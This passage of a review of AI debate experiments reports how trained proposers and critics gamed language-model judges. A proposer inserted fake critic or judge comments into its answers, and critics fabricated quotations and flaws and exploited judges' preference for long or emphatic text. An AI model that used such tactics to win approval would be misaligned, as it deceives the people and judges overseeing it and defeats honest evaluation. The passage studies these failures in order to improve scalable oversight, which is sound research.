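To apply the penalty, someone must decide whether the proposer has exposed a spurious critique or merely called it spurious. A proposer with a wrong answer would gain by calling a true critique spurious, so its complaint may also be a false accusation. The complaint goes to the same judge the critic has just misled. If the judge repeats its verdict on the proposal, the rule amounts to the accusation model's penalty for rejected accusations. That penalty works only while *t*, the chance that the judge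 accepts a true accusation, is well above *f*.

The repair could still help if it is easier to tell whether a critique is spurious than whether a proposal is correct, which depends on the critique. A judge can check a quotation against its source, but to rule on a complaint that a proof is incomplete, it needs to know how much detail a complete proof requires. A developer could also use the answer key to penalize critics for spurious critiques on some problems and hope that they become more honest on others, but neither project tested this.

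Earlier debate experiments have used simultaneous statements. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters could see only what their opponent had said in previous turns. Carro and colleagues chose the same format because earlier work had found that a judge may favour whoever speaks second.

This would stop the critic from tailoring its last statement to the proposer's, but it wouldn't stop the back-stab. A critic could still agree at first and save its accusation for the final statement, where the proposer couldn't answer it. The rules would also have to ban new accusations at that stage, and the judge would have to recognise them. Wells and colleagues were unsure whether such changes would produce a robust game or leave researchers fixing one failure after another.

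### A judge that stayed reliable

Kenton and colleagues, whose reward system is described above, used harder problems and a more capable judge. Their debaters were a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues first trained a proposer with no critic, and it learned to fool the judge. It wrote very confidently, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also began inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

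In one published example, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the problem is to count the orders in which the letters that remain after lunch might be typed. The proposer answered 128, assuming that the ninth and last letter would always come first. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed that letter, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the proposal, which contains the remark "Bob can't find flaws" although no critic took part.

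When training included a real critic, the proposer stopped impersonating one but still took shortcuts. Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training was 74.7%, against 72.6% for the proposer trained alone. A proposer rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and direct reward. Debate's gain in peak accuracy was small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. The lone proposer's accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate levelled off. This difference matters because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

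The Matthews correlation coefficient measured the judge's reliability. It is 1 if the verdicts always match the answer key and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Accuracy would be misleading because a judge who accepted every solution would be right 75% of the time if 75% of the solutions were correct. The coefficient fell steadily when the proposer trained alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

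Part of this stability may have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they did not test whether slower training alone would delay the hacking. But the debaters did not seem to be slowly approaching the same collapse. When Kenton and colleagues matched critics and proposers from neighbouring stages of training, they found that critics may have stopped improving after about a quarter of the run and proposers after about 40%.

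### What the critics learned

The critics in these runs often conceded early in training but rarely later, even though the default prompt told them to confirm correct solutions. Another prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was correct. Critics trained under either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

A trained critic mainly did two things. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which convinced the judge, and it picked at ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The objections about ambiguity occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Most of the critic's success against this judge therefore seems to have come from accusations with some truth in them.

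That balance depended on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to the post by Kenton and colleagues. In response, the team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

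A word limit removes one means of exploiting the judge, but the critic still has an incentive to do so. The limit also makes some true accusations harder to make, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A developer would therefore want to know how each limit affects *t* as well as *f*, which the study does not report. The critic could still reason privately at any length, so the limit did not stop it from looking for errors.

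Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which might have let a critic with no case avoid a loss. In preliminary runs this worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse.

### A bluff that failed

The paper includes a transcript of a false accusation from late in training. The question asks for every *x* such that log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer wrote *y* for log₂ *x*, which turned the three terms into

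*y*, 1 + *y*/2 and (2 + *y*)/3.

In a geometric sequence, the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two. This gives

*y*² − 4*y* − 12 = 0,

so *y* is 6 or −2, and *x* is 64 or 1/4. The proposer checked both. The first gives the sequence 6, 4, 8/3, with a ratio of 2/3, and the second gives −2, 0, 0, with a ratio of 0. The proposer also checked what happens if the first term is zero. Then *x* is 1, the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3, and the sequence is not geometric.

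The critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error". The proposer had said the rule about squares applied only when the first term was not zero, but had then used it for every *y*. The critic called this contradictory and said the proposer had not shown that there were no other answers.

This objection makes no difference to the answer, though it sounds like a careful logical point and describes the proposer's steps more or less accurately. The judge put *y* = 0 into the equation, got 1 = 0, and concluded that zero was not a solution. It also repeated the proposer's check of *x* = 1 and tested both answers again before ruling for the proposer.

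The critic could have made the better objection that some textbooks require the ratio of a geometric sequence to be non-zero, which would exclude 1/4. An objection about definitions might have been harder for the judge to dismiss, because redoing the algebra would not have settled it.

In another transcript, the critic used the same phrase, "single, outcome-changing error", for a real error. The proposer had to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. It worked out that one sum had to be at least about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that number. The critic pointed out that it couldn't, because a cubic equation that needed three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge tried at length to find the right minimum and never did, but it confirmed the critic's point and rejected the solution. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum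 is about 15.97.

Both accusations open with the same phrase, which comes from the critic's prompt, so the judge could tell them apart only by checking the claims. It could solve the logarithm problem itself, so it hardly needed the critic to be honest. The second problem was too hard for the judge to solve, but the critic had reduced the dispute to a claim the judge could test. This second case is closer to what the inventors of debate intended.

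### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was now unlikely to solve the problems on its own, so it had to rely more on the debaters and was easily swayed. The critic responded by routinely making up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. When it did make a valid criticism, it was nearly always about a copying mistake.

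This judge accepted even invented quotations, which suggests that a checkable claim helps only if the judge checks it. The judge had little room to do so in an evaluation of under 50 words.

The team next gave the proposer a rebuttal. With the weakened judge, verdict reliability and accuracy were both highest in debates with a rebuttal, lower with a critic but no rebuttal, and lowest with no critic. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge had without one. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

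The proposer used its extra turn to correct the record, but it also learned, like the critic, to write in bold and capitals and to accuse its opponent. Although both sides argued badly, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal, and its verdicts improved. This is evidence against the simplest version of the regress argument, in which each new level of accusation repeats the errors of the last.

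One transcript from these runs shows the two debaters disputing each other's conduct. The proposer had to find *x* + *y*, given that *y* is three quarters of *x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. It correctly found *x* = 256/81 and *y* = 64/27. It also used calculus to explain why *x* and *y* could be different, although the answer did not depend on this. The critic named no error but asked the judge to "carefully examine" the calculus, which it called crucial.

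The proposer replied that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and that the critique was "baseless". The critic had described the role of the calculus a little inaccurately, but the proposer made this sound much worse than it was. The judge ignored the quarrel, checked the sum in a few lines, and ruled for the proposer. A judge can do this when the original question is easier to settle than the dispute about conduct.

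Kenton and colleagues published five transcripts. Two contain bluffs, and the judge rejects the bluffs in both. The team chose the transcripts to illustrate particular behaviours, so they are weak evidence of how often bluffs fail. Readers know about the bluffs that worked only from the team's description of the weakened judge and the decline in its reliability.

### Critics told to lie and critics paid for the truth

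Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters they had prompted to mislead. They instructed misaligned proposers to hide a mistake that led to a wrong final answer, and misaligned critics to convince the judge of the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

At first the proposer obeyed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ignoring the instruction was the easier way to win.

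The critic changed less. Facing the weakened judge, it continued to invent arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the judge believed them. The rewards may explain the difference. Telling the critic to defend a wrong solution works against its reward, but telling it to attack a correct one does not, so training would not remove the false attacks as long as the judge kept believing them. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did against an ordinary critic, which matches what Wells and colleagues found.

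Kenton and colleagues largely accept such lies, since the developer keeps only the proposer's answer, but the same model plays both roles. In their post, they warn about AI training in general that a model that often gains reward by getting around what its users want might learn that the ends justify the means and act accordingly elsewhere. If so, rewarding the model for inventing quotations as the critic might make it less honest in other roles. The rebuttals show that the proposer can learn similar tactics, but the study did not test whether such habits spread beyond debate. Using separate models for the two roles might reduce the risk, but would take twice the memory.

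Kenton and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, rewarding the critic for honesty. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. One version only classified solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The other was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or supporting it, and it improved only slowly.

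So the model could often classify solutions correctly but had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. If resistance was the cause, it may also explain part of the standard judge's success against bluffs, because a judge that rarely changes its verdict will reject many false accusations. It will also reject true ones, so both *f* and *t* would be low in the accusation model.

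The critic in this experiment gained nothing from a false accusation, which removes the first cause that Wells and colleagues identified. The experiment suggests that incentives to be honest may not be enough to produce a useful critic. The critic may have known exactly what was wrong and still failed to persuade the judge, whereas the honest debater in the physics debates could not locate the flaw in the obfuscated arguments.

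### Why the two projects came out differently

The projects differed in several ways at once.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the starting model's ability | Starting model solved a little under two thirds |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Critic's private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No fixed limit |
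| Critic's visible turn | Up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, except in debates with a rebuttal |
| Judge's reliability | Fell sharply with Llama, gradually with Qwen | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions, so Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning. Easy problems also give an honest critic few errors to find. If 90% of proposals are correct, a critic that makes only true accusations can win at most 10% of its debates, and any further wins have to come from false accusations. In the DeepMind runs, about a quarter of solutions were still wrong at the peak, so critics had more real errors to find.

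When debate works, proposers improve and true accusations become rarer, so a larger share of the critic's possible wins depends on fooling the judge. Giving the proposer harder problems would restore the balance for a while, but the judge would find them harder too.

The length limits left the critics trained by Wells and colleagues little room to look for errors but plenty for rhetoric. The DeepMind critics could think for as long as they liked but had to make their case in a short paragraph. They also came to dominate when their word limit was removed, so length is probably a large part of the explanation.

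The judge's strength also mattered. Kenton and colleagues got far more fabrication when they weakened their judge, and the Qwen judge resisted its critic for longer than the Llama judge did. But even the Qwen judge, which started out almost perfect at this task, came to reject more correct proposals. Skill at mathematics evidently does not guarantee that a judge will resist a critic trained against it.

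It is harder to say how much the last word contributed. The critic spoke last in the main DeepMind runs and the judge stayed reliable, so giving the critic the last word is not enough to make a judge unreliable. With the weakened judge, the rebuttal both lengthened the debate and gave the proposer the last word, and either could have helped. The longer debates run by Wells and colleagues also had a rebuttal, but the critic spoke again after it, and the judge's reliability fell sharply. These results hint that speaking order may matter more than the number of turns, but they come from different models and judges. A direct test would add a second critique to the DeepMind debates.

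The critic also sees the whole solution before it chooses what to attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Simultaneous final statements would not remove this advantage. Kenton and colleagues regard it as partly desirable because it pushes the proposer to be exceptionally convincing.

The judge's task may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on the final answer and warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues won by complaining about incomplete proofs, and the team suspected that different instructions to the judge might have reduced the problem. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both projects in their October 2026 paper, still describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

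### Accusations without an answer key

Without an answer key, Wells and colleagues would have known that the judge was rejecting more proposals, but not that the proposals were correct. They might have taken the rejections as a sign that the critic was getting better at finding mistakes. For tasks with no clear answer, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and checking the results with a more powerful judge. That would reveal errors the stronger judge avoids, but not errors both judges make.

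False accusation may also carry over to new problems more easily than real skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their runs with a fifth of the training problems. A proposer rewarded for correct answers got worse at problems it had not seen, while a proposer trained alone against the judge lost less of its ability to earn the judge's approval. They suggest that mathematical skills tend to be specific to a problem, whereas a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem. They did not run this comparison for critics, but complaining that a proof is incomplete seems to be a good example of a tactic that carries over, because a critic can do it without understanding the problem.

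An accusation of manipulative framing has the same advantage. A debater can say "My opponent is trying to frighten you" after almost any argument that mentions a danger. The judge in the logarithm debate could reject a general complaint by working out the answer, but the judge in the bridge debate cannot. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect judges to have much more trouble separating persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

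Measuring the accuracy of final answers would also miss much of what accusations of manipulation are about. Holland and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate debates by the information their transcripts convey as well as by whether the verdicts are correct. Both training projects mainly measured whether the proposer's answer was right. If a proposer had become more accurate but also more manipulative in how it explained its answers, that measure would have shown only the improvement in accuracy.

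The finding that proposers improve despite dishonest critics may not carry over either. A correct answer is still the best protection against a false accusation in mathematics, even if it often fails, but in a dispute about framing it might be safer to leave out whatever the critic is likely to attack. The proposer in the bridge debate could learn not to mention the fatal accident, although the town needs to know about it.

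## Tests with fixed debaters: does the judge check the accusation?

During training, the critic and the proposer both keep changing, so a bad verdict may result from a cleverer accusation as easily as from a careless judge. Experiments that don't train the debaters avoid this problem, because researchers can show a judge the same solution with and without an accusation and compare the verdicts.

Early experiments of this kind gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts that short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard reading questions, but that debate did help in 2023 and 2024 when only the debaters could see the text. A 2024 study found little or no benefit when judges could see everything the debaters saw.

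### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also let the judge see everything. One copy of a language model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why. After two more rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family judged the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

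According to the prompt for the programming problems, the critic could win by agreeing with a correct solution and would lose if the judge accepted a solution it had attacked. Conceding therefore had some value, as in the version of the accusation model that rewards concessions, although nobody trained the critic on these outcomes. Most accusations were true. The published counts imply that 97% were true for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, 85% for the larger of two Qwen models, 83% for gpt-oss-120B and 67% for the smaller Qwen model. Critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they attacked correct ones.

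The team scored judges by macro-F1, which, like the Matthews coefficient, does not flatter a judge who approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *m*),

where *a* counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *b* the times it gave it wrongly, and *m* the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an F1 of 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

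Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points compared with consultancy for Gemini, 15.7 for Claude Opus and 14.0 for the larger Qwen model, though the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 when the team simplified the judge's prompt. Debate made no measurable difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen model, but the tests could have missed a gain of three to five points. The improvement came mostly from catching errors. With the larger Qwen model, wrongly approved solutions fell from 16.0% of all cases to 8.7%, while wrongly rejected ones stayed at about 3.5%.

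### Verification and testimony

Unlike the other three, the two pairings that gained nothing had critics that were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges that did less checking once a critic had spoken. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy and 31% of the time in debate. For the judge of the smaller Qwen model, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. The judges in the three successful pairings checked at least 91% of the time with a critic present. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes this as the difference between verifying a claim and summarising testimony.

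In one successful check, the problem was to find a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, *s*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, and that the proposer's program would accept totals below it. The judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the sizes add up to at least 5, and rejected the program.

In one failed case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge appeared to check the program by writing out a table of test cases, but the table included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

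*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is enough for someone to evaluate the claim. The critique counts only if the verifier upholds it within a fixed amount of effort. A critic may also complain that an answer is too obscure to check, but must identify the gaps. In the training runs by Wells and colleagues, the complaint that a solution fell short of a complete proof often won. Under this definition, it would not qualify unless the critic named a missing step.

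There is reason to doubt that even the successful judges were filtering out false accusations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that with the larger Qwen model, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", although its prompt told it to verify everything. Some of the drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics err more on hard problems, but the published error rates also support their conclusion. A judge that always copied this critic would have been right about 89% of the time, and the actual judge was right about 88% of the time.

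The high rates of checking are compatible with the rubber-stamping because they are for verdicts that turned out to be correct. When the judge of the larger Qwen model reached a wrong verdict in debate, it had done its own checking in only a minority of cases, and the gpt-oss judge had done none. A judge can also work carefully through the test a critic proposes without looking for a reason to doubt the critic. The checking rates depend on labels that Claude Opus assigned from a questionnaire, which the team had not yet compared with human labels. Rubber-stamping does little harm when 85% of accusations are true, but a critic trained to win would exploit it.

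Telling the judge to be sceptical did not reliably help. The original prompt warned that proposers have an incentive to deny bugs and told the judge to trace the code itself. Under that prompt, the larger Qwen model's judge rejected one correct program that both debaters had endorsed. In this case the false accusation came from the judge, which said that a line of code would corrupt the end of a list even though the line above prevented that. Removing the warning and the instruction to trace the code raised this judge's macro-F1 in consultancy by eight points and hardly changed its score in debate. With gpt-oss, the same change lowered the debate score by 5.5 points, partly because more of the judge's verdicts were garbled.

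The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together in two of them. Both also depend on how capable the models are. When the team gave the larger Qwen pairing a judge as strong as its critic, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge caught more errors on its own.

In the comments on the post, another debate researcher raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 rewards a judge for giving a balanced mix of verdicts, which might favour debate. The team replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. The second was that a critic who may agree is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was not adversarial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about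 critics who benefit from false accusations.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions when the two AI systems could adopt each other's answers, compared with 49.2% in standard debate. But this method assumes that the systems reason honestly.

The answer key can also be wrong, in which case researchers will count some true accusations as false and some false ones as true. The team found faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming test. The instructions for one task included both the start and end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Researchers relying on that test would have counted a critic's false accusation against a correct program as true.

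### Picking the most damaging accusation

The research group Arcadia Alignment tried to approximate training without changing any model. It used best-of-*N*, which generates many attempts and keeps the one that scores best for the debater's side. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". The critic favoured critiques that lowered the score, and the proposer favoured solutions that kept a high score despite those critiques.

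Suppose a correct solution scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after three different critiques, and a wrong one scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. The wrong solution has the higher average score, 0.65 to 0.6. If the critic always picks its most damaging critique, the correct solution wins, 0.5 to 0.1. But if one critique of the correct solution were a false accusation that cut its score to 0.05, the wrong solution would win, 0.1 to 0.05.

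Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from a programming test, a set of grid puzzles and a set of proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, the same selection method raised the judge's approval but made the chosen solutions less accurate, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic reduced the number of solutions the judge approved and raised the proposer's accuracy.

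This happened even though the prompt forbade the critic to concede, so every correct solution faced a false accusation. The false accusations did not cancel the benefit of the true ones. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to average accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics computed a counterexample, and hurt on one problem where even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect overall, and selecting among ten critiques is much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning. Such selection also cannot show whether a critic would learn one trick that works on every question.

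A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while using the same critiques to find the harshest one helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests that much of the judge's error was random and could be averaged out.

In one published example, a critique succeeded even though its own calculation was wrong. The problem concerned a random walk that has to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula for the expected number of steps. For a tree with a centre and two leaves, the formula gives 6. The winning critique gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's score for the solution fell to zero. The right answer is 5: one step to the first leaf, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other leaf. The critic was therefore right that the formula fails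 for this tree, but wrong about the correct value. A weaker critique of the same solution had miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula worked for that input.

Arcadia Alignment also noticed that false accusations can hurt the critic who makes them. To save money, the team had turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic looked for errors in front of the judge. It often listed several flaws and then found that they were not flaws before it reached a real one. By then, the judge was "very suspicious". In the accusation model, the earlier claims would lower *t*, the chance that the judge accepts a true accusation. The team did not measure the size of this effect. A critic that could reason privately would avoid the suspicion by discarding its bad objections before speaking, but the judge would then lose a useful warning sign.

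### When a reply helps

The experiments seem to disagree about whether debaters should answer each other before the verdict.

| Study and task | Could the critic agree? | Extra turns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, code and puzzles | Yes | Both sides | None measurable |
| Elasky and colleagues, mathematics, weakest judge | Yes | Both sides | Macro-F1 fell from 0.625 to 0.575 |
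| Arcadia Alignment, code and puzzles | No | Proposer only | Proposer became more accurate |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | No | Proposer only | Proposer became less accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics, weakened judge | Yes, but rarely did after training | Proposer only | Verdicts and accuracy improved |

Part of the answer is the number of false accusations to correct. When critics could agree with a solution, they seldom attacked a correct one, and the verdict was usually settled after the critic's opening. In the three successful pairings, verdicts with and without the later speeches matched at least 94% of the time. A critic that has to attack every solution gives the proposer many more false accusations to correct.

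A reply also has to give the judge something it can check. On the programming problems, Arcadia Alignment told the proposer to trace its code on the critic's input and point to the line where the critic went wrong, which a judge can follow. It is much harder to tell by reading whether a command in a Lean proof does what the proposer says, so the judge may have had to trust the proposer. The prompt forbade the proposer to concede, and the team had picked questions that the model usually got wrong or nearly so, so many replies denied true accusations. On the Lean proofs, adding replies made the judge more likely to approve solutions, while the chosen solutions got worse. That is consistent with the judge trusting replies it could not check, though the team did not test this explanation. It found that letting the proposer think for longer helped more on these proofs than debate did.

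The weakest judges were also the most easily swayed. On the programming problems, the later speeches led the judge of the smaller Qwen model to approve 104 solutions it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 it would otherwise have approved. Its error rate barely changed, so the speeches had mostly made it more likely to approve solutions. The two projects also differed in that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured whether the judge was right, while Arcadia Alignment measured whether the solutions that survived were right. This matters because a judge can misjudge many solutions and still tend to prefer the better ones.

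### People, models and panels as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as models. They gave each of 507 people one exchange about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words per side. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic, so the researchers could measure both corrections and new mistakes.

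People's accuracy rose by 16 points after they read a debate (see the introduction to AI debate above), but fell from 51% to 49% among those who heard from a single AI adviser. Their confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. Among those who read a debate, the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

The study recorded verdicts and confidence, not whether anyone checked a claim. The best hint about whether people check claims comes from the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues. Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The gap may exist because better judges prefer physical evidence, so telling people to look for it might not help. Still, an accusation of manipulation starts a dispute about motive.

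AI judges gained less from Carro and colleagues' debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates but could still be talked out of a right answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge but not far beyond it. Their results with human judges do not fit that idea easily, because the gap in capability was presumably widest there.

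A panel might be harder to fool than one judge. The majority vote of human judges was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individuals improved by nearly as much, so most of that gain came from reading the debate. Discussing the case afterwards did not raise accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate than single judges. The researchers gave some panel members a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring the panel to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven judges did no better than three. Discussion helped only in panels that mixed different models, where it raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those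 judges also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a false accusation that fools one copy will probably win the others' votes too. Panels of different models should be harder to exploit, but the debaters in this study were not trained against any panel. A critic trained against a mixed panel might find accusations that fool every member.

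### No test of accusations of manipulation

No published experiment on AI debate appears to isolate accusations, true or false, that an opponent is manipulating or deceiving the judge. The accusations in these studies are about programs, grids, proofs and facts.

Liu and colleagues came closest, since they measured the effect of manipulation. Each of the four kinds of manipulation they tested moved verdicts by an estimated 7 to 11 points, though none had a clear effect on its own. But nobody in their debates pointed out the manipulation or falsely alleged it. Speaking order mattered more than the manipulation. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, even though the second speaker had the last word. An accuser who relies on having the last word might therefore do worse with people than the training runs with AI judges suggest.

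*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) covers the related subject of how language models defend themselves against attacks on their character. It describes Budzynska and Reed's formal dialogue game, in which the target of such an attack may simply deny it. The denial gives a judge no more to check than the attack did.

That is the main obstacle to applying the verification results to manipulation. The judges who benefited from accusations had a program to trace or a grid to compare, but the judge in the bridge debate has nothing similar for checking a motive.

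## Experiments on how people respond to false accusers

A judge who cannot check a debater's motive must still decide how to treat an accusation of manipulation. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people respond in this position, though their participants were students and survey-takers who were not judging an AI debate. The results matter because many debate proposals make a person the final judge.

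An accusation can affect what people believe about the accused, how much they trust the accuser, and what they decide about the original question. In the bridge debate, a judge might believe that the proposer's framing was manipulative, trust the critic more as a result, and still vote to replace the bridge. Under the 2018 rules, a debater loses for misleading conduct that the opponent exposes, so a judge who believed the charge would have to rule against the proposer. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judges to rule only on the answer. A judge following that instruction should change the verdict only if the accusation is relevant to whether the bridge should be replaced.

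### Accusing others of one's own misdeed

Rucker and Pratkanis (2001), in *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic*, tested whether people can escape blame by accusing others of what they did themselves. In the first of four experiments, 58 undergraduates watched a video of three people playing a game. In each of 12 rounds, every player promised to cooperate and then voted in secret. The scores showed that one player kept breaking the promise, but not which one. Half of the students saw a version in which Player B asked angrily, "Which one of you was lying?" These students gave B an average of 3.97 on a nine-point scale of dishonesty and competitiveness, compared with 5.34 from students who saw no accusation. Ratings of the other two players were 1.0 and 0.4 points higher with the accusation.

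This experiment doesn't show that the students excused a liar, because nobody told them who had lied. An honest player has more reason to complain than a cheat does, so the students could reasonably take B's anger as weak evidence of innocence. The same inference would mislead a judge in AI debate, where a critic who faces no penalty gains by accusing every time.

In the second experiment, with 43 students, some also saw questionnaires suggesting that B was keen to win. These students thought worse of B, but the accusation still lowered B's rating (higher is worse) from 7.00 to 5.63. Among the other students, it lowered the rating from 5.53 to 3.50. A suspected player who made the accusation was rated about the same as an unsuspected player who didn't. Rucker and Pratkanis concluded that suspicion doesn't weaken the tactic, but with about 11 students in each group, they could easily have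 missed a difference.

Another experiment, with 83 students, used a written story about Jack, who takes a copy of a stolen chemistry test and gets a high score. If Jack said nothing, readers put the likelihood that he had cheated at 7.67 out of 9. If he revealed who had handed out the copies and told the teacher he suspected some classmates of cheating, their rating fell to 6.50 or 6.32, depending on whether he spoke before or after the teacher became suspicious. Suspicion of classmates who had never had a copy rose from 2.84 to 3.50 or 3.34. Here too, the accuser was not simply lying, because his report about the copies was true.

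About 77% of the same students predicted that the teacher would become more suspicious of the student who had stolen the test if he accused someone else. They already knew that this student was guilty, which makes the prediction less surprising. Still, people who expect a false accusation to backfire may not guard against it.

The accusations mostly affected beliefs about the misdeed itself. Readers considered Jack more honest if he accused others, but no more moral or trustworthy. All four samples were small, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

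### Trust in the accuser

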